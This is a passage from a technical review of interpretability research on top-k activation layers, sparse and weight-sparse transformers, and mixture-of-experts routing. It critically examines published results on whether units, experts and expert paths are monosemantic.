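A top-k layer makes it easier to search for features encoded in pairs of units because few units are active on each input. A layer of 8,192 units has about 34 million pairs, but with k = 8 only 28 are active on any one token. A researcher could collect the inputs that activate each common pair and apply automated interpretation to the pair as if it were one unit. In combinatorial superposition, pairs should have much clearer descriptions than the individual units. Since a pair is active less often than either of its units, the comparison should include random pairs that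 are active as often as the pairs being tested.

*Emergent Specialization* (2025) uses pairwise correlations and clustering to look for neurons that act together on rare tokens. Pairwise statistics alone could miss an efficient combinatorial code. For example, if eight units represent 28 equally common features, one for each pair, every two units have the same correlation of −1/7, so no clusters appear even though every feature depends on a particular pair.

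Interventions can test whether the network uses combinations of units. Suppose a unit in the next layer is active only when units 1 and 2 are both active. Silencing either one removes the next-layer unit's output, and silencing both has no additional effect, so the joint effect is half the sum of the separate effects. If units 1 and 2 contributed independently, the joint effect would equal the sum. If either could activate the next-layer unit alone, silencing one would have no effect but silencing both would.

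A detector for red circles would give the same result as the pair in this example, so the researcher also needs to check whether each unit has the same effect alongside different partners, as in the earlier example of swapping the red unit for the green one. The researcher should use combinations that occur naturally, because the network's response to an artificial one may be poor evidence of how it usually encodes features.

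Testing larger sets becomes impractical, since a layer of 8,192 units has about 92 billion sets of three. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, propose a way to narrow the search. They treat each unit as either on (+1) or off (−1). For each set of units, they multiply the states and the network's output together, then average over inputs. A large value, positive or negative, shows that the output depends on the set's joint state. Their algorithm estimates the combined importance of groups of sets and discards the groups that matter little. It also discards units that only duplicate information from the others.

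They tested the method on a function of four on-or-off variables. The joint state of variables 3 and 4 had a value of 5/8, compared with 1/8 for each alone. The method recovered the importance of every variable exactly, while eight common methods for measuring importance did not. The tested method ignores activation strengths, which can carry information in a top-k layer, but it could identify sets for the interventions above. The feature-channel method of Adler and colleagues finds combinations from the weights instead, but they have not yet been able to apply it to large real-world networks.

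## Language models trained with top-k layers

Takahashi et al. and Korznikov et al. both trained language models with a top-k rule from the start. Takahashi et al. apply the rule to the hidden state, the vector that a transformer layer passes on for each token, so everything the layer passes on about a token has to fit into 64 active units. Korznikov et al. apply it only to the neurons inside each MLP layer, where the eight active neurons add their output to a residual stream that has no limit on active units. Those eight have to represent only what one layer adds, so the number of features present, s, should be much smaller. Takahashi et al.'s hidden states are also narrower than these MLP layers, with 1,024 or 2,048 units compared with 8,192, which makes a shortage of units more likely.

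### Competition in the hidden state

Takahashi and colleagues trained Llama-architecture models with 8, 16 or 24 layers on about 20 billion tokens of educational web text. During the first fifth of training, winning units output their ordinary activation f(x) and losing units output αf(x), where α fell steadily from 1 to 0. Halfway through this phase, a losing unit still passed on half its activation and received half its usual gradient, so it could learn before it started to win.

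The last two layers have no top-k rule. In an 8-layer model, applying the rule to these layers too raised the perplexity from 16.1 to 19.4. *Perplexity* is e raised to the power of the cross-entropy, so a perplexity of 16 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among 16 tokens.

The paper's results for its largest pair of models, with 24 layers and 2,048 units, contradict its conclusion that the top-k rule "does not materially degrade language-model performance".

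| Test | Dense model | Top-k model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out training text | 9.3 | 11.6 | – |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 11.7 | 22.0 | – |
| ARC-Easy | 64% | 33% | About 25% |
| ARC-Challenge | 30% | 21% | About 25% |
| HellaSwag | 37% | 28% | 25% |
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 28% | 25% |
| Winogrande | 53% | 52% | 50% |
| LAMBADA | 39% | 35% | Near 0% |

Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, fell by 31 points. The top-k model scored about as well as the dense model on OpenBookQA and Winogrande, but the dense model was close to guessing on both. LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, is the only test where the dense model scored far above chance and the top-k model came close to matching it. Perplexity alone also understates the loss in performance. A dense model with half the width had about the same held-out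 perplexity as the top-k model (11.8), yet it answered 56% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly.

In 8-layer models with 1,024 units, the perplexity was 14.7 without the top-k rule, 15.8 with k = 512, 16.1 with k = 64 and 18.8 with k = 8. Letting half the units win already caused about four fifths of the rise in cross-entropy at k = 64, so most of that rise doesn't seem to come from the small number of winners. If f is a ReLU, the layer also discards every negative value in the hidden state, which could explain much of the rise. Widening the k = 64 model from 1,024 to 4,096 units made up for the loss, lowering the perplexity to 10.2, but 8,192 units brought no further gain. The accuracies in the same comparisons are unreliable, because the model with k = 128 has exactly the same six accuracies as the dense one, which looks like a copying error.

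Units in the top-k models were more selective than those in the dense models, as measured by token entropy. Average entropy was between 6 and 7 in the top-k layers of every 24-layer model, compared with about 9.4 in the early layers of the dense models and 8 to 9 near their output. Entropy also rose sharply in the last two layers of the top-k models, where units don't compete. Comparing layers within a model holds the training data and loss constant, but the layers without competition are also the closest to the output.

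An entropy of 6.5 corresponds to an even spread over about 90 tokens if the logarithm has base 2, or about 665 if it is natural. Either way, the average unit responded to many tokens, which could share one broad meaning or have several unrelated ones. The dense hidden states are also a weak baseline because they have no privileged basis, so there is little reason to expect features to line up with single units. Their activations can be negative, but the entropy formula needs positive shares, and the paper gives no rule for negative values.

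Takahashi and colleagues then intervened on single units. They chose units with low semantic entropy, labelled them by hand from the tokens that activated them most, and added a constant of 5 to 30 to one unit's activation at every position. After the prompt "Once upon a time", raising a "work" unit led the model to write about a power plant and a challenging project. Raising a "science" unit produced a story about scientists, and raising a "number" unit produced a string of number words with almost no grammar. These units clearly influence the text in the direction of their labels. But the paper gives only one sample per unit and no success rate, and the units tested were those that looked most promising. The constant is also added before the competition, so the raised unit pushes a weaker unit out of the 64 winners, and part of the effect may come from losing that unit.

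Early in training, unit 894 responded selectively to the word *work* only in the lower layers. By the end, it did so in almost every layer. A feature that persists like this uses one of the 64 places in the hidden state at each layer, which leaves fewer for features that need several units. Takahashi and colleagues did not test whether other features use combinations of units.

### Width against sparsity in the Sparse Transformer

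Korznikov and colleagues trained their Sparse Transformer on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer applies a ReLU before the top-k rule. They trained 35 five-layer models, one for each combination of seven widths (256 to 16,384 neurons per MLP layer) and five settings of k (8, 16, 32, 64 and no limit). All 35 had the same random seed and were trained on the same 4.9 billion tokens in the same order.

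To limit dead neurons, the researchers assigned new random weights every 1,000 steps to any neuron that was active on fewer than 5 in a million tokens. With 8,192 neurons and k = 8, an average neuron is active on about 1 token in 1,000, so this threshold applies only to neurons that are almost never active. At the end of training, 3.5% of the neurons in this model were dead, compared with 22.9% in a model with 16,384 neurons and the same k. Doubling the width therefore added only about 4,700 live neurons per layer to the roughly 7,900 in the narrower model. The researchers used the model with 8,192 neurons and k = 8 for all further tests.

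They summarised the final losses of the 35 models with the formula

L = 1.696 × M⁻⁰·⁰³⁸ × k⁻⁰·⁰¹⁵,

where L is the cross-entropy and M is the width divided by 256. Lowering k from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3%, and increasing the width 2.3 times brings it back down. This trade-off looks cheap, but the formula is only approximate. It predicts a loss of 1.441 for the main model, which actually had a loss of 1.466. The error is more than half the size of the effect that the formula attributes to lowering k from 64 to 8.

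The increase in width is larger when compared with a dense layer. The main model, with k = 8, needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match the loss of a dense model with 1,024, though it used far fewer on any one token.

### What the units respond to

Korznikov and colleagues sampled 100 neurons from each of four models and scored them by automated interpretation, using GPT-4o-mini to write and test the descriptions. The main model averaged 0.866 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 0.91), compared with 0.605 for the dense model with the same loss and 0.667 for the dense model with the same width. They report a 43% improvement over the model with the same loss, but guessing would score 0.5, and the main model's margin above that level is about 3.5 times as large.

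The average score of 0.866 is still consistent with some units being polysemantic. If omitted meanings caused all the errors, then by the earlier formula for the expected score, 1 − r/2, the descriptions would have missed about 27% of what activated the neurons. The judge must have caused some of the errors, so this is only a rough estimate.

This kind of test also favours rarely active units, and the Sparse Transformer's neurons are active much less often than a dense model's. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole 0.2 gap between the two models of equal width, but comparing units that are active equally often would help to measure the bias.

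The researchers also examined the contexts in which 20 randomly chosen neurons, four from each layer, had high, middle and low activation, and found a specific concept for every neuron. Many responded to a word in a particular setting, such as *listen* when a character did not listen, or *from* in phrases like "tired from playing". These neurons resemble the feature for "the" in physics texts discussed earlier, and a wide layer has room for many of them.

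Weak activations were less consistent. One neuron in the fourth layer responded most strongly to colons and dashes just before a story reveals something surprising, as in "something they had never seen before:". At half strength, it responded to the first word of the revelation. At a tenth of its maximum, it responded to *that*, *it* and *in*, including in a sentence about a boy who regretted throwing a telephone away. It is hard to tell from four examples whether these belong to one vague feature or several.

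Korznikov and colleagues call the neurons a "ground truth" for testing other interpretability methods, meaning both that the MLP's output is a sum of known vectors and that the neurons are meaningful. The first is true by construction, with at most eight vectors in the sum, even if every neuron is polysemantic. The evidence for the second is the scores and examples above, which come from one training run on very simple text. The researchers note that the neurons mostly represent surface patterns, characters' states and storytelling conventions, and that a model of this size cannot reason abstractly.

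### Small circuits, with and without competition

If each neuron has one meaning, a few neurons might explain a single prediction. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the main model assigns *eat* a probability of 0.98. The researchers ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and searched for a small set that could keep it high. They found 11 neurons that preserved 95% of the probability when all the others were silenced. Silencing only those 11 reduced it to a fifth, while silencing 11 random neurons had almost no effect.

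The roles of the 11 neurons fit the sentence. Some in the first layer are active for *for*, *something* or *to*. Others represent hunger or the presence of a named character, and neurons in later layers promote *eat*. Setting the hunger neuron to −5 times its normal activation made *eat* much less likely and unrelated verbs such as *spin* and *wonder* more likely. This value is unnatural because a ReLU never produces a negative activation.

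Of 16 prompts, 15 reached the 95% level with 50 neurons or fewer. Those 15 needed between 3 and 49 neurons, with a median of 12. A small set can be sufficient without being necessary. Three neurons were enough to predict *mirror* after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but silencing them left 91% of the original probability. Other neurons can evidently support the same prediction, so several units may share a function even when each looks monosemantic.

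The 11 neurons are a small fraction of about 41,000, but a ten-word prompt produces only about 400 activations, because each of the five layers has eight winners for each word. The attention heads also keep working when the other neurons are silent, so the 11 neurons don't produce the prediction by themselves. Korznikov and colleagues did not look for circuits in their dense models, so it is impossible to say how much the top-k rule contributed.

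*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that ordinary dense models can have small circuits too, using Llama 3.1 8B. Previous comparisons had measured the output of the MLP, where the outgoing weights have already mixed the neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used each neuron's own activation, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They then improved their estimate of each neuron's effect on the prediction. On a test of subject–verb agreement, where the model must, for example, choose *are* after "The parents", about 200 neurons accounted for almost all of its preference for the correct verb. Circuits of sparse autoencoder latents were no smaller.

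The figures of 12 and 200 aren't comparable, since the first is for single prompts in a tiny model and the second is for a family of sentences in a model with 8 billion parameters. But Arora and colleagues' result means that a small circuit is poor evidence of monosemantic neurons, because a neuron that matters for verb agreement can also take part in many unrelated circuits. On questions about the capital of the state that contains a given city, the researchers found small sets of neurons for steps such as identifying the city's state, and changing a set altered the answer. A computation can therefore involve few neurons and still encode each step in a combination of them.

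### Compressing the units into a dense layer

Korznikov and colleagues also used their model to study how polysemantic neurons arise. They took the middle MLP layer, with 8,192 neurons and k = 8, and trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to reproduce its output from the same input. The narrow layer's squared error was 7.8% of the size of the target on their normalised scale. To see how the narrow layer represented each original neuron, they averaged each of its neurons' activations over all inputs on which the original neuron was active.

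About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the average activation associated with one sparse neuron, and about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of a dense neuron's association. One dense neuron, for example, combined sparse neurons that promoted body parts after *own*, verbs after *they*, time expressions after *upon*, and *again* or *in* after *together*. The figure of 150 follows largely from the figure of 20. If each of N = 8,192 features uses w = 20 of n = 1,024 neurons, the earlier formula gives an average of Nw/n = 160 features per neuron.

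These counts may overstate how widely each feature spreads. Up to eight sparse neurons are active on any token, so the average for one of them also includes dense neurons that respond to the others. The same problem affects the finding that sparse neurons often active together had more similar sets of dense neurons. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the average distance was 0.29 for these pairs and 0.44 for pairs rarely active together. We would expect some of this difference even if every sparse neuron had its own separate dense neurons, because two neurons that are active on the same inputs produce similar averages.

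The weights provide separate evidence of mixing. Korznikov and colleagues predicted each dense neuron's weights by averaging those of its associated sparse neurons, with stronger associations counting more. The predictions had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the true weights, and shuffling the associations lowered it to 0.15. The dense neurons were thus partly mixtures of the features they represented, as superposition theory predicts.

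The experiment shows how a network can pack features that had their own units into a narrower layer. But it changes both width and k, because the dense layer has an eighth of the neurons and no limit on how many can be active. If eight features each use 20 neurons, up to 160 neurons can be active together, so a layer with k = 8 could not use this code. A narrow layer with the top-k rule would have to drop or merge features. Training such a layer, and a dense layer with the full 8,192 neurons, would separate the effect of width from the effect of k. The copying task also differs from next-token prediction, which might put less pressure on the layer to preserve rare features.

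### Whether width explains the one-hot result

The Sparse Transformer's neurons appear monosemantic, while those in Anthropic's one-hot models are polysemantic. A difference in layer width could explain this, since cross-entropy favours merging features in one unit only when the layer has too few units.

The published scores support part of this explanation.

| Neurons per MLP layer | Score without top-k | Score with k = 8 |
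|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.565 | Not published |
| 1,024 | 0.605 | Not published |
| 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.866 |

Without competition, making the layer 32 times wider raised the score by only 0.10. At the full width, adding the top-k rule raised it by another 0.20, so width alone is not enough. Scoring the two narrow models with k = 8, which Korznikov and colleagues have already trained and released, would show whether the rule also needs width. If a shortage of units causes merging, the model with 256 neurons should score much lower than the one with 8,192.

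Other differences could matter as much. The Sparse Transformer has eight winners, so unlike a one-hot layer, it doesn't need a separate unit for each combination of features. Children's stories also contain fewer distinct features than most text, and resampling silent neurons keeps more of the layer in use. Scores for k = 16, 32 and 64 would also show whether neurons become less selective when features can spread over more winners.

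The two results may not conflict. Bricken and colleagues reported only that neurons in the one-hot models *could* be polysemantic, and with an average score of 0.866, some neurons in the Sparse Transformer could be polysemantic too. Neither team published the proportion of polysemantic neurons or tested whether pairs or larger sets of neurons encode features in the Sparse Transformer or models like it. In the earlier calculation for this width and k, four features at a time could use two units each with few errors, so the size of the layer doesn't rule out such codes.

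### Milder competition and sparse weights

Anthropic's SoLU is a softer form of competition, in which strong activations suppress weaker ones without setting them to zero. According to Korznikov and colleagues, its designers noted that this can hide polysemantic neurons by making some of their activations small, without removing the extra meanings.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) mainly restrict the connections between units. They train transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains. Each unit then has few connections, so spreading a concept over many units leaves fewer connections for other computations.

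These models also apply a top-k rule to activations, but it generally keeps a quarter of the values at each point in the network, compared with about one in a thousand in the main Sparse Transformer. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between performance and interpretability, but too much worsened it. With sparser weights, the models could have more active units before their features became polysemantic, so a small k may be only one way to get selective units.

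The rule, which the researchers call AbsTopK, ranks activations by absolute value, so the layer can keep a strongly negative activation. For example, one unit in the string-closing circuit is positive after an opening bracket and a double quotation mark, and negative after an opening bracket and a single quotation mark. A second unit detects either kind of quotation mark, and an attention head uses both units to choose the right closing mark. With an ordinary top-k rule and a ReLU, the network would need separate units for single and double quotation marks.

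We could call the first unit monosemantic, because its sign encodes a single variable, the type of quotation mark. But a unit's sign could also encode two unrelated features in the same way. AbsTopK therefore allows the chance collisions that Lecomte and colleagues found, which an ordinary top-k rule would prevent.

For 20 simple coding tasks, Gao and colleagues found circuits that were on average about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss. Only some units kept the same meaning across all the training text. Concepts remained spread over several units that also served other purposes, particularly in the more complex tasks. The researchers suggest that a small amount of superposition across groups of a few units may help the network. Another possibility is that their layers, with thousands of units instead of millions, are still too narrow. The models also take 100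 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models with similar abilities.

The size of an activation can also carry information. One unit's activation takes different values outside a list, in a simple list and in a nested list, so a test that only checks whether the unit is on or off would miss the nesting depth it represents. The unit computes this depth by averaging over the preceding tokens. The researchers therefore predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

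In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examine single connections instead of units. They remove one weight, find the tokens where this changes the model's predictions most, and ask a language model for a short rule that describes those tokens. To test the rule, they restore the weight only where the rule holds. If the rule is good, this should recover most of the lost performance, and restoring the weight everywhere else should recover little. For one weight in the code model, the rule that the current token is *import* or *from* passed this test almost perfectly.

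They counted a weight as interpretable if its rule still worked on ten new samples of text. In the code model from Gao and colleagues, 15.0% of the sampled nonzero weights passed. Drori had trained two models with the same architecture on simple stories, and 9.6% passed in the weight-sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. In Pythia-70m, a dense language model, only 0.4% passed. The paper's abstract gives 12 to 31% for the sparse models, which does not match its table of results. Dense networks may have small circuits, as Arora and colleagues found, but their individual connections are much harder to describe.

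The test misses some meaningful weights because the rules can use only nearby tokens. A weight needed a score of 0.75 to pass. One that helps the code model close strings scored −0.98 when the rule could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could look back eight tokens. Features that depend on what a sentence means would fail the test for the same reason.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also found a neuron in Drori's sparse model whose positive and negative values have different meanings. Its largest positive values occur for verbs of speech, such as *announced*, *whispered* and *said*, and its most negative values mostly for *is* and *are*. They examined the 20 most influential of its 86 nonzero input weights. Six raise the neuron's value for verbs of speech, and three lower it for verbs such as *thought* and *believed*, so much of the neuron's selectivity comes from weights that exclude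 similar words. Many of the other 11 respond to commas and full stops, which often come just before *is* and *are* in these stories and may explain the negative values.

Those values are from before the activation function, GELU, which is a smooth variant of ReLU. GELU leaves 3.7 almost unchanged and turns −7 into nearly zero, so the next layer receives a clear signal for *whispered* and almost none for *is*. The paper does not mention a top-k rule for this model. If an AbsTopK rule replaced the GELU, *is* would produce the stronger signal, and the neuron would be polysemantic for every layer that receives its output.

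## Mixture-of-experts routers as top-k layers

The top-k language models described so far exist mainly for research, but mixture-of-experts models, which apply the same rule to much larger units, are widely used. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) note in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that the ten top-ranked language models with published architectures all have experts. In these models we can ask what a single neuron inside an expert stands for and what the whole expert stands for, and the answers may differ.

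### How a router selects experts

An expert is usually a small MLP with its own neurons. For each token, the router multiplies the hidden state x by a weight matrix to get one score per expert. It keeps the k highest scores and turns them into positive weights gᵢ, typically with a softmax. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs Eᵢ(x):

y = Σ gᵢEᵢ(x).

If a router gives four experts scores of 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0 for a token, and k = 2, it selects experts 1 and 3. A softmax over these two scores gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Experts 2 and 4 don't process the token and receive no gradient from it.

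In an ordinary top-k layer, a unit's activation is both its score and its output. A router computes its scores separately from the experts' outputs, so *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) points out that a selected expert may still output almost nothing. Training usually includes a *load-balancing loss*, which penalises the router for sending most tokens to a few experts and so helps prevent dead experts. Each expert is a block of neurons that is selected as a whole, so the top-k rule limits how many blocks are active but not how many neurons are active within each block.

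OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b selects 4 of 32 experts in each layer, and the open research model OLMoE-1B-7B selects 8 of 64. Both therefore activate one expert in eight on each token, whereas about one neuron in a thousand wins in the Sparse Transformer. Since text contains far more than 64 features, every expert has to handle many of them. Only adding experts can fix this shortage of units, but training can affect whether the features that share an expert are related.

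### Neurons inside experts

Herbst and colleagues used sparse probes to compare neurons inside experts with neurons in dense MLP layers. They tested 12 models, matched by the number of parameters active per token, on 58 concepts from grammar, LaTeX, code and ordinary text. For each concept, they trained probes using 1 to 64 neurons on every layer, and on every expert in the mixture-of-experts models, and kept the best result.

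A single neuron in an expert often classified a concept about as well as a larger group did. Probes on dense layers did much worse with one neuron but caught up as they used more. Models with sparser routing tended to score better. Mixtral-8x7B, which selects a quarter of its experts, beat its dense counterparts but scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects about 6%.

Two features of the design favour the experts. First, each probe uses only the tokens that the router sent to its expert. Suppose an expert receives one eighth of all LaTeX tokens, and one of its neurons is active on exactly those. The neuron's F1 would be 1 on the filtered sample but 0.22 on the full sample, where it would miss seven eighths of the LaTeX tokens. Filtering can also unbalance the sample, which Herbst and colleagues balanced beforehand. If an expert receives 90% of the LaTeX tokens and 10% of the others,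 then 90% of its sample is LaTeX. Unless the researchers rebalanced it, a probe that always predicted "LaTeX" would have an F1 of 0.95 without using any neuron.

The other problem is the selection of the best expert. A dense model has one candidate per layer, while Mixtral has 256 experts in total and Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144, which gives many more chances to find a good neuron, or one that scores well by chance. Chance also matters more with sparse routing because each expert receives fewer tokens. From 5,000 tokens, an average expert in Mixtral would receive 1,250, leaving about 310 for testing. In Qwen3-30B-A3B it would receive about 310, leaving about 80. Both effects grow as routing becomes sparser, so they could produce some of the reported trend by themselves.

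Total parameter count is unlikely to explain why mixture-of-experts models have cleaner neurons. OLMoE, with about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters active, had cleaner single neurons than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family. The objections about filtering and the choice among experts still apply to this comparison. A stricter test would divide the dense model's neurons into as many random groups as there are experts, and give each group's probes the same tokens as one expert's.

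The difference is large and consistent across the four types of concept, so I don't expect these problems to account for all of it.

 

Herbst and colleagues then treated whole experts as units. For each expert, they used automated interpretation to generate a label from the 20 passages in which its weighted output gᵢEᵢ(x) was largest, then tested the label on ten passages that activated the expert and ten that activated others. For most experts, the label's F1 score was above 0.8. The labels describe narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, completing chemical suffixes, or continuing lists of Iranian provinces and districts.

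To check that the labels describe real effects, the researchers wrote test sentences for 30 OLMoE experts. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, an expert should be active on *the* and promote *room*. In most cases the expert was the largest contributor to the target word in its layer or among the top eight. But OLMoE selects only eight experts per layer, so being in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% for random selection. The contrast between the two kinds of sentence supports the labels, though it doesn't show that an expert has no other role.

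### Unrelated features in one expert

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) looked for those other roles. They contrasted two hypotheses about how experts divide up fine-grained topics and constructions, which they call micro-domains. Under the *domain specialisation hypothesis*, each expert handles related micro-domains, such as anatomy, diseases and surgery, while under the *superposed specialisation hypothesis* it handles several unrelated ones.

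Researchers used top-k sparse autoencoders to break the hidden states of two mixture-of-experts models, gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, into latents. For each expert, they found the 20 latents that best predicted when the router would select it. A language model described every latent, and a clustering algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert had a single domain, its 20 latents should all fall into one group. On average, they fell into 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, each measured in one late layer. The router selected one expert both for C preprocessor directives and for spices and herbs.

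Twenty latents assigned at random to 50 equal groups would fall into about 16.6 of them, so the experts are more coherent than chance. How much more is uncertain, because real clusters are rarely equal in size. If ten of the groups held 80% of the latents, random assignment would fill only about 12. Predicting exactly one group per expert is also too strict for a broad domain, since medicine could easily cover several of the 50. And an expert that did one job in many subjects, such as closing brackets, might have latents with very different descriptions. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group inputs that are alike or inputs that need similar processing. If experts group inputs by the processing they need, an expert could look polysemantic from its inputs and still have a single function.

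Unrelated features might end up in the same expert for two reasons. The first is that they interfere with each other less than related features do, as is also the case when features share neurons. An expert can handle both spices and preprocessor directives with little interference because they almost never occur together, unlike anatomy and diseases.

The second reason is load balancing. If a training batch contains only a few subjects, the load-balancing loss still pushes the router to spread the tokens over all the experts. The router then has to divide each subject's tokens among many experts, and over the course of training each expert receives some tokens from many subjects. This explanation looks weaker for OLMoE, whose batches contain 4 million tokens and therefore many documents, unless the training procedure balances smaller portions separately. Neither explanation has been tested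 directly yet. An obvious test would be to train the same model with and without the load-balancing loss.

The researchers also wrote descriptions of each expert from its 45 most predictive latents. A language model used these descriptions to predict whether the router would select the expert in each of 100 passages. The router had selected it in 15 of them.

| Basis for the prediction | F1, gpt-oss-20b | F1, OLMoE |
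|---|---|---|
| Always predicting "selected" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Tokens most often sent to the expert | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Description from passages with the largest outputs | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Description from predictive latents | 0.49 | 0.60 |

The third row uses the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues, who reported scores above 0.8. Much of the difference comes from their test, which used ten passages of each kind. Always predicting "selected" on such a test gives an F1 of 0.67. In one setting for gpt-oss-20b, the descriptions from latents had a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.64, which would give an F1 of roughly 0.72 on a balanced test. The original test also used passages with especially large outputs and accepted a looser match. Even so, a score of 0.49 leaves much of the routing unexplained, and a description that lists many unrelated features is hardly a simple account of an expert.

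### How far the findings agree

An expert can be polysemantic even if its neurons are not. Suppose a router sends LaTeX brackets, spices and preprocessor directives to an expert with 1,000 neurons, which uses different neurons for each. A probe would find neurons that each respond to one kind of input, even though the router selects the expert for three unrelated kinds. Chaudhari and colleagues found a similar mismatch between representation and routing in their toy networks, where experts that cleanly represented one feature were selected on only 67% of the inputs that contained that feature alone.

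The interference argument suggests that the same neurons represent both spices and preprocessor directives. Sparse probes for preprocessor directives could easily miss this overlap if few of their negative examples mentioned spices.

The labels for whole experts are harder to reconcile with the clusters of latents, but RouterInterp identifies when the router selects an expert, while the labels come from passages where the expert's output is largest. An expert might be selected for a dozen features but strongly affect the prediction for only one or two. Recounting the clusters with each token weighted by the size of the expert's output would show how often this happens.

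Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, provide some evidence at both levels. They scored each neuron on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, including the router's weight. They compared the top 6.25% of neurons for each type of text in six models. Two samples of the same type shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while different types shared 15% to 24%. Random sets would share about 6%.

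Neurons that were important for only one type of text were concentrated in certain experts, with 13% to 23% of experts holding 66% to 83% of them. The router also sent these experts more tokens of that type, but the same experts contained neurons for other types too. Part of this pattern comes from how importance was measured, since a neuron scores higher when the router selects its expert more often. After the researchers corrected for that, the link between an expert's neurons and its routing weakened but did not disappear. The text types are also very broad, so a neuron that matters only for medical text could still respond to several unrelated things within it.

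### Sets and sequences of experts

If single experts are polysemantic, the set of selected experts might still identify a feature. Each layer has 35,960 possible sets in gpt-oss-20b and about 4.4 billion in OLMoE.

The set of experts a router selects depends on meaning. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that, in a model with 8,192 experts, 86% of the experts selected for *bank* differed between a river and a financial context. The few experts selected in both contexts mostly handled function words. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1 tends to select similar experts for tokens that strongly activate the same autoencoder latent. But a compositional code, in which each expert keeps its own meaning, would also produce both results.

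*Beyond Geometric Complementarity* (2026) examined how selected experts work together in six models. The experts' outputs overlapped, and each selected expert accounted for more of the missing part of the output than a competing expert would have. This advantage shrank when the other selected experts were present. The selected experts seem to do related, partly redundant work on the same token. They don't appear to form a code in which every expert is essential, but the study measured directions in the output, not their meanings.

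Theory also gives a reason to expect ambiguity when several experts are active. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound on the error in estimating individual experts from data that show only their combined output. The bound grows as Δ⁻⁽²ᵏ⁻²⁾, where Δ is the smallest difference between two experts. Halving Δ has no effect on the bound when k = 1, but multiplies it by 4 when k = 2 and by about 16,000 when k = 8. The bound applies to simple statistical models and may be pessimistic, but it fits the general point that data constrain the sum of the selected experts more tightly than they constrain each expert.

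Ye and colleagues recorded the top-scoring expert for each token in nine consecutive layers of gpt-oss-20b and grouped tokens with identical sequences of experts, or paths. One group contained words for cholesterol, sugar and fat in several languages, and another contained brand names. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a colon followed different paths in a Python type annotation, before a list and in a time of day. They conclude that single experts are polysemantic but paths are monosemantic.

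A path resembles a product quantisation code in which each layer is a block with one winner. Choosing one of 32 experts at each of nine layers gives about 35 trillion possible paths, far more than the 10 million tokens in the sample. Tokens that share the same path are likely to be similar in some way, regardless of what the experts do.

The numerical test also doesn't show that paths are less ambiguous than single experts, because it didn't use the paths themselves. A router's scores depend on only part of the hidden state, so Ye and colleagues separated that part from the rest and clustered the tokens in each. At least 95% of the sampled clusters were interpretable in both parts and in the full hidden state. Ten tokens from one cluster included an average of 4.3 different tokens in the part that affects routing, but 1.1 in the rest, where clusters mostly repeated a single word. This shows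 that routing depends on something more abstract than the word itself.

No study seems to have directly tested whether combinations of experts within a layer carry meanings that the individual experts don't. The test suggested earlier for pairs of neurons would be easy to apply here, because 32 experts form only 496 pairs, and a token that selects four experts activates six of them.

### Architectures built for monosemantic experts

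Another approach is to remove the shortage of experts, as Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) did in *Monet* by building language models with 262,144 experts per layer. Storing that many separate experts would take too much memory, so each expert combines two parts, with 512 options for each part. In one version, expert (i, j) consists of first layer i and second layer j. The number of parameters grows only with the square root of the number of experts.

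The experts are therefore not independent. Each first layer belongs to 512 experts, and the router chooses first and second layers separately. If it selects first layers 1 and 2 and second layers 1 and 2, all four combinations are active, so it can't select only (1, 1) and (2, 2). The number of units that can vary freely is closer to 1,024 than to 262,144.

Monet performed nearly as well as dense models of similar size. Across eight benchmarks, the better 4.1-billion-parameter version averaged 51.1%, compared with 52.0% for a dense model with 3.8 billion parameters. Park and colleagues show individual experts with clear themes, including one for chemical compounds. They also report that they could remove knowledge of particular subjects or languages without harming general performance. But removing a group of experts tests only their combined effect, so each expert could still have several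 roles.

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, focused on the neurons. They began with dense models trained on records of chess games, where the board position provides known features. Neurons in wider layers matched these features better. Adding a top-k rule to the neurons usually improved the match too, especially in larger models, although the sparsest setting was not always best.

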